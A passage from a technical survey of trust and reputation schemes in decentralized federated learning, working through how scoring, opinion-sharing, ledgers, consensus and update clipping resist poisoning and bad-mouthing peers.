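With unequal factors, the score no longer estimates how often the neighbour behaves well. A neighbour that passes the test in four rounds out of five ($p$ = 20%) scores 0.5 on average, the same as a stranger. If its bad rounds come at random, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so readings of 0.4 and 0.6 are both ordinary.

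The formula can be used to check which tests are accurate enough to feed the score. The movement test raises false alarms in about half of late rounds, so used alone it would keep every honest neighbour's score at about 0.24. At the error rates of Shrestha and Joshi's screening, an honest neighbour would score about 0.65 on moderately uneven data and 0.46 on very uneven data, while a malicious one would score below 0.1 in both cases. Honest and malicious scores would remain far apart, but a cut-off at 0.5 would exclude the average honest neighbour on very uneven data.

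Graded verdicts can lower an honest neighbour's score too much. The formula still applies, with $p$ as the average shortfall from a perfect verdict. If a peer used Sentinel's weights as verdicts, a neighbour whose model did slightly worse than the peer's own and earned 0.8 every round would end up with a score of 0.5, even though it had never failed the test. The peer should therefore either rescale graded verdicts so that ordinary honest updates get close to 1, or convert them to passes and failures first.

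All of this assumes that the test misjudges honest peers more or less at random, which is often untrue. A peer that is the only one with images of the digit 3 may fail a distance test in nearly every round, so its score falls like an attacker's. Remembering past rounds averages out occasional mistakes, but a peer that the test consistently misjudges keeps a low score.

### Counting without forgetting

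Some schemes give old behaviour as much weight as recent behaviour. In *A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi, 2025), each peer uses Multi-Krum, a filter that keeps the models closest to one another, to drop a fixed percentage of the models it receives each round. A neighbour's trustworthiness is the number of its models that passed the filter divided by the number it has sent.

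The filter always drops the same percentage of models, so some fail even when every neighbour is honest. If a peer receives eight models and drops two, the average pass rate is 75% regardless of who sent them, so the rate is useful only for ranking neighbours. It also starts at zero, so a new neighbour has the same score as a proven attacker. Herath and colleagues reduce both effects by using trustworthiness only to choose partners. To rank the neighbours it might ask for a model, a peer combines their trustworthiness with how rarely it has asked them before, then multiplies the result by the share of its requests they have answered. A neighbour with a poor record can therefore get another chance, provided it answers when asked. The peer bases each model's weight in the average on the model's accuracy on a sample of the peer's own training data.

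The table compares this plain share with three versions of the Beta score. Each neighbour first behaves well for 100 rounds.

| Rule | After 100 good rounds | Bad rounds in a row needed to fall below 0.5 | After 3 bad rounds, then 10 good | Long run, 1 bad round in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share, nothing fades | 1.00 | 101 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Beta, both factors 0.95 | 0.95 | 14 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
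| Beta, both factors 0.8 | 0.86 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Beta, 0.8 for good and 0.95 for bad | 0.86 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The plain share penalizes an honest peer least when the test occasionally misjudges it, but an attacker with a good history can poison for a hundred rounds before its score drops below the 0.5 given to an unknown peer. Setting both factors to 0.8 catches the attacker almost as quickly as the two-factor version does, and penalizes a misjudged honest peer much less. The drawbacks of the method in the fourth row are justified only if attackers are likely to behave well for a while to win back trust.

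### Making good behaviour wait

Another way to slow recovery is to raise a score only after sustained good behaviour. *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this in a defence for learning with a server. The server probes each participant by sending back a slightly altered copy of that participant's last update, then measures how much the reply differs from that copy in direction and size. Every participant starts with a score of 1. A suspicious reply lowers the score by 0.1, scaled by how abnormal the reply was, and the server permanently excludes anyone whose score reaches zero. The score rises again only after several good rounds in a row, and Yan and colleagues suggest requiring ten.

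Suppose a participant sends one bad update in every ten rounds, each costing exactly 0.1. It never completes ten good rounds in a row, so it earns nothing back and is out after its tenth offence, within 100 rounds. Under the two-factor Beta score, the same participant would hover around 0.65 indefinitely. Delayed credit is therefore much better at wearing down an attacker that poisons at regular, fairly short intervals. (An attacker that waits longer between offences does collect credit.)

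The rule has the same effect on honest participants if the test is noisy. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest participant has about a 60% chance of getting through any given ten rounds without being flagged. At 20%, the chance is 11%, so the participant would seldom regain points while it kept losing them. Yan and colleagues could use the rule because they designed their probe to avoid mistaking unusual honest participants for attackers. But when they compared deductions of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the largest caught attackers in the fewest rounds but also lowered the scores of honest participants, and they chose 0.1. A peer that relies on a simple distance test, which makes far more mistakes on uneven data, should be slower to exclude anyone permanently.

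### Scoring by results

A peer can also skip the test of each update and judge its neighbours by what happens to its own model. In Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *DeFTA*, each peer averages the models of a few randomly chosen neighbours, trains the result and checks whether its training loss has gone down since the last round. Every neighbour that took part shares the credit or the blame:

$$c_j \leftarrow c_j - w_j\,(\ell_{\text{now}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

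Here $c_j$ is the confidence in neighbour $j$, which starts at 0, and $w_j$ is the weight its model had in the average. One round isn't enough to tell which neighbour caused a rise in the loss. Over many rounds, a malicious neighbour keeps appearing in rounds where the loss rises, while an honest one that was picked alongside it also appears in rounds where the loss doesn't rise.

A peer picks a neighbour in the next round with probability proportional to $e^{f(c_j)}$, where $f(c) = c$ for negative confidence and $f(c) = 0.2c$ for positive confidence. Suppose a peer has three honest neighbours with confidence 1, 2 and 3, and a malicious one with −3. Without the factor of 0.2, it would pick them 9%, 24%, 66% and 0.2% of the time, and so would learn mostly from one neighbour. With the factor, it picks them 27%, 33%, 40% and 1.1% of the time. The factor spreads the peer's choices more evenly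 over the honest neighbours. Because negative confidence is not scaled down, the peer still rarely picks the attacker, though slightly more often than it would without the factor.

DeFTA has no forgetting factor, and the first rounds largely fix its scores, because confidence depends on changes in the loss, which are large early in training and tiny near the end. If a neighbour builds up a confidence of 2 and then turns malicious, its confidence falls below zero only after the peer's loss has risen by a total of $2/w_j$ in the rounds when the neighbour takes part. An attacker that does obvious damage reaches that total quickly, but one that only stops the model from gaining its last few points of accuracy may never reach it.

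When damage makes a peer's model unusable, Zhou and colleagues have the peer restore a saved copy and treat the loss as having risen by infinity. According to their pseudocode, this permanently cuts off every neighbour that took part in that round, including any honest ones picked alongside the attacker.

Zhou and colleagues tested 20 honest peers against between 1 and 40 malicious ones that added random noise to a model before sending it. On handwritten digits, one attacker cut accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, when peers kept no scores. With scores, accuracy was 96.8% against one attacker and 91.0% against 40. On small colour photographs, a simple network's accuracy fell from 49.0% without attackers to 23.4% against 40. Random noise is easy to detect, so these results are little evidence of how well scores work against subtler poisoning. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the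 scores cut links between honest peers whose data differ a lot. They recommend choosing neighbours with similar data from the start, but a peer then loses much of what it could learn from others.

### Thin evidence and mixed evidence

A Beta score of 0.5 can belong to a stranger or to a neighbour with a long record of one bad round in five. Both distributions have the same mean, but the standard deviation is 0.29 for the stranger and 0.15 for the other neighbour, whose $r$ and $s$ are both 4. A peer may well want to treat the two differently.

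DMTT, the method that Vaishnav and colleagues built for networks of moving devices, lowers a score when the evidence behind it is uncertain. The score helps to decide whose models a device averages, but the evidence for it comes from reports about the network, not from tests of model updates. Each device reports who its neighbours are, and a device that has just exchanged messages with another checks that its own name is on the other's list. With $a$ and $b$ as the running counts of confirmed and contradicted reports, both fading by a factor of 0.9 per round, the score is

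$$T = \frac{a}{a+b}\;\exp\bigl(-5\,\max(0,\;U-0.3)\bigr)$$

where $U$ is the standard deviation of a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. Vaishnav and colleagues argue that a device that alternates between true and false reports would keep a moderate average but a high uncertainty, so its influence would stay small.

With these settings, the penalty misses a device that alternates between truth and lies. $U$ is at most $0.5/\sqrt{a+b+1}$, so it can exceed the penalty threshold of 0.3 only when $a+b$ is below about 1.8. With one report per round, $a+b$ climbs towards 10, so the alternating device ends up with $U \approx 0.15$ and no penalty. Its score stays near 0.5, well above the 0.25 that DMTT requires before a device's model can enter the average. If the counts start at 1 each, the usual choice, $U$ starts at 0.29 and the penalty never applies to any device. The penalty can therefore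 apply only when there is little evidence about a device, and only if the counts start lower.

Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the alternating device's score from 0.5 to about 0.39 without lowering the score of an honest device with a 10% false-alarm rate. The effect is modest because inconsistency raises $U$ only slightly once there is plenty of evidence. A larger forgetting factor for contradicted reports would lower the alternating device's score more. The published experiments don't test the penalty, since the malicious devices in them lied in every round. Their scores fell to about 0.01 and those of honest devices rose to about 0.99, as they would have with the average alone.

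### Choosing the forgetting factors

The Beta score has a simple dividing line. It equals 0.5 when $r$ and $s$ are equal, and in the long run that happens when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1-\rho_2}{1-\rho_1}$$

Neighbours that get bad verdicts more often than this end up with a score below a stranger's, and the rest end up above it. With factors of 0.8 and 0.95, the right-hand side is 1/4 and the threshold is $p$ = 20%. With any two equal factors, the threshold is 50%. The ratio between the two fading rates therefore determines which neighbours the peer comes to distrust, and the size of the rates determines how quickly.

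The line should lie between the rates at which honest and malicious neighbours fail the test. A peer can estimate the honest rate by running the test on a trial network without attackers. On very uneven data, Shrestha and Joshi's screening failed 23% of honest updates and 88% of malicious ones, so a line at 20% is too strict. Reducing $\rho_2$ from 0.95 to 0.9 moves it to 33%. Honest neighbours' scores then settle at about 0.59 and malicious neighbours' scores at about 0.14. An attacker that poisons in one round out of seven would fail the test in about 32% of rounds, so its score would also stay just above 0.5.

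## Combining scores into a network-wide estimate

A first-hand trust score is based only on one peer's tests, but other peers often have their own scores for the same neighbour. Network-wide trust, which many papers call global trust, combines these scores into one estimate.

### What other peers can add

Averaging several peers' scores for a neighbour reduces random error. With four peers, the standard deviation halves if their errors are independent, but often they aren't. Four peers that run the same distance test on the same unusual but honest model will probably all reject it, and the average will be as wrong as each score.

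Other peers' records also help a peer assess a new neighbour, since another peer may have already observed that neighbour for a hundred rounds. Von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024), in *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*, point out that a peer could also learn about participants whose models it never examines. This matters in large networks, where exchanging models with everyone is impractical.

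Even an honest peer's opinion of another peer depends on the data the honest peer holds, and a malicious peer can lie. It can falsely report low trust in an honest peer, which is called bad-mouthing, or vouch for an accomplice.

### Averaging opinions

Gholami and colleagues merge opinions by repeated averaging. Write $\tau_{il}$ for peer $i$'s first-hand trust in peer $l$, and $\hat\tau_{ij}^{(m)}$ for its network-wide trust in peer $j$ after $m$ rounds of averaging. Then

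$$\hat\tau_{ij}^{(m)}=\sum_{l\in N(i),\,l\neq j} v_{il}\,\hat\tau_{lj}^{(m-1)},\qquad v_{il}=\frac{\tau_{il}}{\sum_{k\in N(i),\,k\neq j}\tau_{ik}}$$

In each round of averaging, peer $i$ averages its neighbours' current scores for $j$, giving more weight to the neighbours it trusts more. The average leaves out $j$'s opinion of itself, so no peer can raise its score by rating itself highly. The first-hand scores stay fixed during the averaging, which all takes place within one round of training. Gholami and colleagues do not give a starting value, but first-hand trust is the natural choice.

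Suppose A, B and C are honest, D is a liar, and all four are connected. The honest peers trust one another at 0.85 and D at 0.25. D reports a trust of 0 in B. To score B, A asks C and D. C's opinion gets a weight of 0.85/1.10, or 0.77, and D's gets 0.23, so A's score for B falls from 0.85 to 0.77 × 0.85 = 0.66. C does the same with A's opinion and also gets 0.66. Both start the next round from 0.66 and fall to 0.51, then to 0.39 in the round after.

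A second liar, E, makes things worse. If the honest peers also trust E at 0.25, and D and E each report a trust of 1 in the other, the scores change as follows.

| Rounds of averaging | Honest B, one liar | Honest B, two liars | Liar D, with E vouching for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

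After two rounds, the honest peers trust a liar more than they trust one another, although none of them has seen any new evidence.

### Why the liar decides the limit

The neighbourhood $N(i)$ does not include $i$ itself, so A's own evidence about B enters only through the starting value. After that, A replaces its score with a mixture of other peers' scores in every round. C does the same. D never changes its report, so the liar is the only constant source of opinion in the network. If D always reports $r$, and $h$ is the weight that an honest peer gives to the other honest peers (0.77 here), the score after $m$ rounds is

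$$\hat\tau^{(m)} = h^m\,\tau + (1-h^m)\,r$$

The share of the honest evidence, $h^m$, shrinks towards zero, and the liar's report is all that remains.

Lowering trust in the liar, D, only slows the fall in B's score. With a trust weight of 0.25, D halves B's score in about three rounds, and with a weight of 0.05 it takes about twelve. Only a weight of exactly zero would stop the fall, and a Beta score never reaches zero.

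Gholami and colleagues adopted their formula from Liu and Baras, who intended the averaging to run until the scores stop changing. That is the worst choice against a node that keeps reporting false scores. Liu and Baras did recognise that a malicious neighbour might report 0 for a good peer and 1 for a bad one.

The averaging can also fail when no node lies about its scores. Suppose D poisons only A and sends honest updates to B and C. With the forgetting factors used earlier, A's first-hand trust in D settles near 0.05, while B and C each score D at 0.86. One round of averaging discards A's own evidence and raises its score for D to 0.86. Over further rounds, all three scores converge to the plain average, 0.59, so A ends up trusting D more than it would trust a stranger. B cannot tell A's justified low score from bad-mouthing.

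### Limiting a liar's influence

The simplest remedy is to average only once. In the example, one round lowers B's score to 0.66 with one liar and 0.54 with two, both still well above D's score. But each peer then receives only its neighbours' first-hand opinions, which matters little in a well-connected network.

A peer can also reserve a fixed share $a$ of the score for its own evidence in every round:

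$$\hat\tau_{ij}^{(m)}=a\,\tau_{ij}+(1-a)\sum_{l\in N(i),\,l\neq j} v_{il}\,\hat\tau_{lj}^{(m-1)}$$

The honest evidence is now constant too, and the scores settle between it and the lies. With $a = 0.5$, B's score settles at 0.69 with one liar. With two liars, B settles at 0.62 and D at 0.34, so B correctly ranks above D again. The peer that D targeted for poisoning would give D a score of 0.37, while the others would give it 0.69. The share $a$ has to be substantial, because with $a = 0.2$ a single liar still pulls B down to 0.45.

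Another remedy, from Liu and Baras, is to add better-secured nodes called headers. The headers' first-hand scores enter every round of averaging as constants. If A and C each receive a score of 0.85 for B from one header, and they trust that header at 0.85, B's score settles at 0.66. Liu and Baras keep the headers anonymous so that attackers cannot single them out, which means ordinary peers can't recognise them either and may trust them less. If A and C trust the header at 0.5, B's score settles at 0.57.

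EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, uses pre-trusted peers in a similar way. Each peer divides its trust among the others in shares that add up to 1. A peer's score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the score of the peer that gave it. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing. In every repetition, a fixed fraction $a$ of all trust goes directly to the pre-trusted peers.

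That fraction prevents a closed group from absorbing all the trust. Suppose honest peers give 5% of their trust to a group of liars by mistake, and the liars trust only one another. Without pre-trusted peers, trust flows into the group and never leaves, so the liars eventually hold all of it. With $a = 0.1$, their combined score settles at 31% of the total, and with $a = 0.2$, at 17%.

Pre-trusted peers have to be well placed to give strong protection. *Resilient consensus protocol in the presence of trusted nodes* (2014) studies networks that try to agree on a value rather than on trust scores. According to the paper, a network withstands any number of attackers if its trusted nodes form a connected dominating set, meaning that every other node has a trusted neighbour and the trusted nodes can all reach one another through trusted nodes alone. In a ring of 20 peers, such a set needs 18 members.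 In a network with one central peer connected to all the rest, that peer is enough, but the design is then close to having a server again.

Many schemes ignore the opinions of peers whose trust scores are below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, A would ignore D, ask only C and keep B's score at 0.85. But first-hand trust measures how good a peer's models are, and a peer that sends good models can still lie about others. If D trained honestly and earned a trust score of 0.85, its opinion would count as much as C's, and a single round of averaging would cut B's score to 0.43.

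It therefore makes sense to judge peers' reports separately from their models. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this in a related setting, where a network answers users' requests with language models and a sample of evaluators scores each answer from 0 to 10. The paper compares the plain average of the scores with the median, a trimmed mean that drops the extreme scores, and a weighted average that adjusts to each evaluator's record. In its simulations, the robust rules stayed closer to the true quality than the plain average when some evaluators lied.

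The median would also work for trust opinions, as long as most of the reports are honest. If A takes the median of its own 0.85, C's 0.85 and D's 0, it gets 0.85. If two liars report 0 and A and C report 0.85, the median drops to 0.43 because half of the reports are false. Small neighbourhoods are therefore as much of a problem for opinions as for model updates.

The adjustable weights can eventually give a dishonest evaluator as much influence as an honest one. After each answer, an evaluator's weight is multiplied by $1+\lambda(0.5-d)$ and kept between a fixed minimum and maximum. Here $d$ is the gap between the evaluator's score and the consensus, as a fraction of the 10-point scale, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. An evaluator that shifts every score by 4 points has a $d$ of about 0.4, so its weight still rises. Honest evaluators' weights rise faster, but all the weights stop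 at the same maximum. Replacing 0.5 with a value close to the gap that honest evaluators usually show would stop the dishonest evaluator's weight from rising.

### Adopting the opinions of trusted neighbours

A peer can also ignore others' opinions when scoring a peer it has its own evidence about. *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Gil and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for networks with one-way links, where a peer may send messages to others that it never hears from. Each incoming message comes with a noisy trust reading between 0 and 1, which averages above one half for honest senders and below it for malicious ones. The receiving peer subtracts one half from each of a sender's readings, adds up the results, and trusts the sender as long as the total is not negative. Its opinion of any peer it hears from directly is then 1 or 0, whatever others report.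 For every other peer, it averages its own previous opinion with those of the neighbours it trusts.

Suppose B hears from a malicious peer Q and has settled on an opinion of 0 about Q. A and C do not hear from Q, but they hear from each other and from B, and both start with an opinion of 1. Each averages B's 0 with its own and the other's opinion, so their opinions fall by a third every round, from 1 to 0.67 and then 0.44, where both stop trusting Q. The averaging is much like that in Gholami and colleagues' formula, but here the constant source is an honest observer. Akgün and colleagues prove that every honest peer eventually classifies everyone correctly if honest peers can all reach one another without going through malicious ones and each malicious peer is heard by at least one honest peer.

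The proof assumes that trust readings eventually expose every malicious peer. In model training, a peer that sends good models but false opinions would pass the tests and stay trusted. One such peer can cancel out one honest observer. If it keeps sending A and C an opinion of 1 about Q, their own opinions of Q level off at 0.5, which is just enough to count as trust under Akgün and colleagues' rule.

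*A Secure Aggregation Protocol for Decentralized Federated Learning* (Baltensperger, 2023) extends the Sentinel defence with SentinelGlobal, which applies the same idea to direct neighbours. Each peer records a 1 for every neighbour whose model it used after Sentinel's tests and a 0 for every neighbour whose model it rejected, and shares these verdicts. In the next round, before testing a neighbour's model, the peer averages its own last verdict on that neighbour with the verdicts of the neighbours whose models it accepted last time. If the average is below a threshold, the peer discards the model without testing it, which saves computation.

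In Baltensperger's example, the first of five peers judges the second. It rejected the second peer's model last round, so its own verdict is 0. It accepted the models of the third and fourth peers, whose verdicts on the second were 1 and 0. The average of the three verdicts is 1/3. A peer's own verdict always counts towards the average, and the averaging happens only once, so a peer that lies persistently cannot control the score as it can under repeated averaging.

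Two details of the pseudocode would need changing. First, if a peer accepted the target's model last round, it also counts the target's vote for itself, which is always 1. Second, a peer that discards a model without testing it records a 0, as if the model had failed the test. If all the honest neighbours discard a peer's models in the same round, they will all report 0 from then on without testing again, so that peer stays excluded even if its exclusion was a mistake. Recording "no verdict" instead, or occasionally retesting discarded peers, would fix this second problem.

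### Keeping opinions on a shared ledger

When peers exchange opinions privately, a liar can tell each of them something different. Von der Assen and colleagues have the peers write their opinions to a blockchain, a record that all participants keep and none can alter alone. A peer's opinion of a neighbour is the cosine similarity of their models, cubed to exaggerate the differences. A program on the blockchain then averages the opinions of all the peers that exchanged models with that neighbour, and everyone reads the same result.

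When the scores are widely spread, the program also treats any score at least one standard deviation from the median as abnormal and divides it by $(2n)^2$, where $n$ is the number of standard deviations. But it does not weight opinions by who gave them, so the penalty can help a liar. Suppose ten peers score one another out of 100, and three liars report 0 for honest peer B while the other six report 90. B's average is 60. If the other nine peers average 90, the standard deviation is 9 and B is 3.3 standard deviations from the median. The program divides B's score by about 44, which leaves 1.4.

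Von der Assen and colleagues tested bad-mouthing with malicious peers that wrote random opinions from the fifth round on. The malicious peers' own scores fell to zero, and the honest peers stopped using their models. But random opinions partly cancel out and are much easier to withstand than a coordinated attack on one peer. In their experiment with poisoned models, four of the ten peers added noise to their models, and the noisy models resembled one another more than the honest ones did. The malicious peers therefore gave one another higher scores than the honest peers gave one another, just by following the scoring rule.

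A ledger makes it easy to see who reported what, but not whether the report is true. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, add the evidence behind each opinion so that others can check it. A round goes as follows:

1. Commit. Each peer publishes a hash of its update, which is a short fingerprint that fixes the content without revealing it. It also publishes the length of the update in each of the model's weight matrices. The network in the experiments has 1.66 million parameters and four such matrices, so that is four numbers.
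2. Reveal. Once all the commitments are in, the peer sends its full update to between four and six validators. These are other peers, and a formula based on the previous block of the ledger selects them, so nobody can choose who judges them.
3. Test. A validator compares the four lengths with the medians of the other updates it holds. It rejects the update if at least two of the lengths are more than 2.5 times or less than a tenth of the median. It also rejects an update that points away from the median direction (a cosine similarity below −0.1).
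4. Publish. The validator signs its vote and publishes it with the ratios and the cosine behind it.

The lengths and the list of validators are public, so any peer can recompute the ratios. If a validator's vote contradicts them, the network permanently removes the validator. The cosine is harder to check because only the validators hold the updates. A peer whose update was rejected can challenge the vote, and the validator must then disclose the updates it used.

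In a network of 20, Abed and colleagues had three, six and then nine validators vote against every update they received. The network removed all the attackers and no honest peers, and the model's accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.8%, compared with 77.6% without an attack. A contradiction in a validator's own published numbers is enough evidence against it, so checking evidence does not require an honest majority of witnesses.

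These dishonest validators cast votes that contradicted their own numbers. A more careful one could publish a false cosine, and the challenge procedure only partly deals with that. Only a peer whose update was rejected may issue a challenge, so nobody can challenge a false approval. Colluding validators who hold most of the voting weight for an accomplice's update can therefore approve it even if it points the wrong way, as long as its lengths are normal.

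Removing liars can also increase the poisoners' share of the network. Abed and colleagues tested a network of 20 peers that included six bad-mouthing validators and four attackers whose poisoned updates looked normal. The network removed all six liars but none of the poisoners, and temporarily suspended four honest peers. This raised the poisoners' share from 4 of 20 peers to 4 of 10, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

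### Agreeing on the evidence first

Peers disagree about a neighbour partly because they receive different updates. If they all had the same updates and applied the same formula, they would calculate the same scores and would not need one another's opinions. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) builds a system, DFL-C, on this principle. The system is designed for groups such as robot swarms, where two members with different models might classify the same target differently.

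In each round, every peer proposes its update to all the others, and the network runs a protocol that makes all honest peers accept the same set of updates. It has two stages:

1. Broadcast. A peer sends its update to everyone, and each recipient forwards what it received to everyone else. Once a peer has received matching copies from $N-F$ of the $N$ peers, where $F$ is the largest number of malicious peers that the system is meant to tolerate, it announces that the update is ready.
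2. Vote. The peers exchange yes-or-no votes on which updates arrived, over several rounds if necessary, until they agree on a common set of at least $N-F$ updates.

A peer cannot wait for more than $N-F$ copies of an update, because the $F$ malicious peers may never answer. The protocol also requires $N \ge 3F+1$. With 10 peers, 3 of them malicious, an update needs 7 matching copies. Any two groups of 7 peers share at least 4 members, at least one of whom is honest and forwarded only one version. So if a malicious peer sends different updates to different peers, at most one version can be accepted. With 9 peers, an update would need only 6 copies, and two groups of 6 might share only the 3 malicious peers, who could support both versions. The condition also guarantees that most accepted updates come from honest peers, since at most 3 of the 7 can come from malicious ones. With 9 peers, 3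 of the 6 could.

Every peer then calculates the same trust scores. The score for an accepted update has two parts:

$$C_i=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{\gamma_1}\sum_{j}\|\delta_i-\delta_j\|^2\Bigr),\qquad T_i=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{v_i}{\gamma_2}\Bigr)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is peer $i$'s update, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are scaling constants, and $v_i$ is the average squared distance between the peer's updates in successive rounds, taken over a fixed number of recent rounds. $C_i$ measures how close the update is to its $N-F-2$ nearest neighbours among the accepted updates, and $T_i$ measures how steady the peer's updates have been. The quality of the update is $q_i=\sqrt{C_iT_i}$ at the default setting, and the running score is

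$$S_i \leftarrow 0.8\,S_i + 0.2\,\frac{q_i}{\sum_k q_k}$$

Each peer multiplies every accepted update by that update's score and adds the results to the shared model. A peer whose update is left out of the common set loses 20% of its score, so a brief delay has little effect.

The score reacts slowly to a change of behaviour. With ten peers of equal quality, each has a score of 0.1. If one turns malicious and its quality drops to almost zero, its score is still 0.08 in the first bad round and 0.05 after three. An attacker that sends the same harmful update every round also gets the highest possible $T_i$, so only $C_i$ lowers its score.

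Sending conflicting updates has a much harsher penalty. Signed messages prove the offence, and the offender's score drops to 0 while any of the last $H$ rounds contains an accusation. Li and colleagues describe this exclusion as permanent, but their formula resets the score to 1 after $H$ rounds without an accusation. With ordinary scores of about 0.1, a returning offender would get ten times the weight of an honest peer, so an implementation should give it a low score instead.

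Peers must use identical inputs to get identical scores, so none can test updates on its own held-out data, which would be its most informative test. DFL-C can therefore only compare updates with one another, and like distance tests, it penalises honest peers with unusual data. It also produces a single model for everyone, so it doesn't suit peers that want models fitted to their own data.

### Message cost and privacy

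Exchanging scores takes little traffic. Suppose each of 100 peers has ten neighbours and sends them its scores for the whole network in each of three rounds of averaging. At 4 bytes per score, each peer sends 12 kilobytes. Sending a model of 1.66 million parameters to the same ten neighbours takes about 66 megabytes. Delay is the bigger problem, because peers must wait for replies in every round of averaging. Gholami and colleagues recommend computing network-wide trust only when a decision requires it, but this saves nothing in model training, where peers use the scores every training round.

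A ledger adds more delay. Von der Assen and colleagues measured 0.47 seconds for combining the models when the blockchain recorded opinions immediately, and about 9 seconds when it added a new block every 12 seconds, as the public Ethereum network does. At Ethereum's prices in April 2024, ten rounds of training with ten peers would have cost 79 dollars. The cost grows with the square of the number of peers, because each peer can record an opinion about every other peer, but a private blockchain avoids the fees.

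DFL-C needs the most communication. Each peer handles on the order of $N^2$ messages per round, and Li and colleagues tested it with no more than 13 peers. Reaching agreement took tens of milliseconds for a small model and from seconds to tens of seconds for larger ones. They call this minimal compared with training time, which is true for their Raspberry Pi computers, where training took one to four hours per round. Training took only 3 to 10 seconds on their machines with graphics processors, so agreement could take longer than training for a large model.

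| Approach | What peers exchange besides their usual models | Extra time | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging opinions | Scores, in every round of averaging | One exchange of messages per round of averaging | Neighbours see a peer's scores for others |
| SentinelGlobal | Last round's yes-or-no verdicts | One exchange, partly offset by fewer tests | Neighbours see a peer's verdicts |
| Opinions on a blockchain | Scores written to the ledger | 0.5 to 9 seconds | All participants see all scores |
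| PoCQ | Hashes, lengths and signed votes | 0.3 seconds, about 8% of training time | Four to six validators see each update before the vote |
| DFL-C | Every update to every peer, plus votes | Tens of milliseconds to tens of seconds | All peers see all updates |

Sharing opinions can also reveal information about peers' data. If A tests models on its own data and gives an honest peer a low score, others can infer that A's data differ from that peer's, and a history of such scores would show which peers hold similar data. Gholami and colleagues warn that sharing opinions may make privacy worse, and that competing participants may refuse to give them. PoCQ uses no private data in its tests, but a challenge forces a validator to disclose other peers' updates. DFL-C gives every update to every peer, and Li and colleagues do not analyse attacks on privacy. Because updates can reveal details of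 the training data, sharing them with every peer suits a fleet of robots with one owner better than competing hospitals.

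## Turning trust into weights

A trust score protects a peer only if it changes how much of each neighbour's model enters the average. The simplest method is to use the score as a weight. Gholami and colleagues give neighbour $j$ the share

$$q_{ij}=\frac{D_j\,t_{ij}}{\sum_{k\in N(i)}D_k\,t_{ik}}$$

where $D_j$ is the number of training examples that $j$ holds and $t_{ij}$ is peer $i$'s trust in $j$, first-hand or network-wide. The peer then moves its own model towards the neighbours' models:

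$$\theta_i^{\text{new}}=\theta_i+\epsilon\sum_{j}q_{ij}\,(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

The step size $\epsilon$ sets how far peer $i$'s model moves. The examples here use $\epsilon = 1$ unless they give the peer's own model a weight. Peer $i$ treats the difference $\theta_j-\theta_i$ as neighbour $j$'s update.

Suppose a peer has five neighbours with equal amounts of data, and it gives four of them a trust score of 0.85 and the fifth a score of 0.10. The scores add up to 3.5, so each of the four gets a weight of 0.85/3.5, or 24.3%, and the fifth gets 0.10/3.5, or 2.9%. A plain average would give the fifth 20%.

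Data size is a weak point in this rule, because neighbours report it themselves and nobody can check it. If the fifth neighbour claims ten times as much data as it has, its share rises to 1.0/4.4, or 23%, which is more than it had without trust scores. A peer should therefore limit the sizes it accepts or ignore reported sizes altogether. Even among honest peers, a model sent to ten others enters ten averages, so Zhou and colleagues divide each peer's data size by the number of peers it sends to. A malicious peer can misreport that number too.

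### Why a low weight needs a size cap

If the fifth neighbour sends an update 100 times the normal size, its 2.9% share contributes 2.9 times the size of an honest update, while the four honest neighbours together contribute 0.97 times that size. The attacker still controls the result. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no weight above zero prevents this unless something also limits the size of updates.

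He and colleagues add that limit in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*. Each peer draws a ball of radius $c$ around its own model and pulls any received model that lies outside back to the surface:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}}=\theta_i+\sum_j w_{ij}\,\min\!\Bigl(1,\ \frac{c}{\|\theta_j-\theta_i\|}\Bigr)(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

Only the length of each update changes, not its direction. If $c$ equals the length of a normal update, the fifth neighbour contributes at most 0.029 of a normal update, whatever it sends.

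The radius is hard to choose. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) gives the value that He and colleagues use in their analysis:

$$c_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_i}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}}w_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|^2}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the total weight that peer $i$ gives to malicious neighbours, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. If every honest model lies at distance $d$ and the weights add up to 1, the malicious neighbours can move the peer's model by at most $\delta_i c_i = d\sqrt{\delta_i(1-\delta_i)}$. With one malicious neighbour in five, this limit is $0.4d$ under equal weights and $0.17d$ under the trust weights in the example. Trust and the cap therefore work well together, but no peer can calculate the radius $c_i$ without knowing which neighbours are malicious. A peer could use the median distance to its most trusted neighbours instead.

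A cap on update size does not replace trust either. In *Hammer and Anvil*'s (2025) experiments with a server, one malicious participant defeated the cap at every setting that left the model usable by scaling its updates to exactly the limit.

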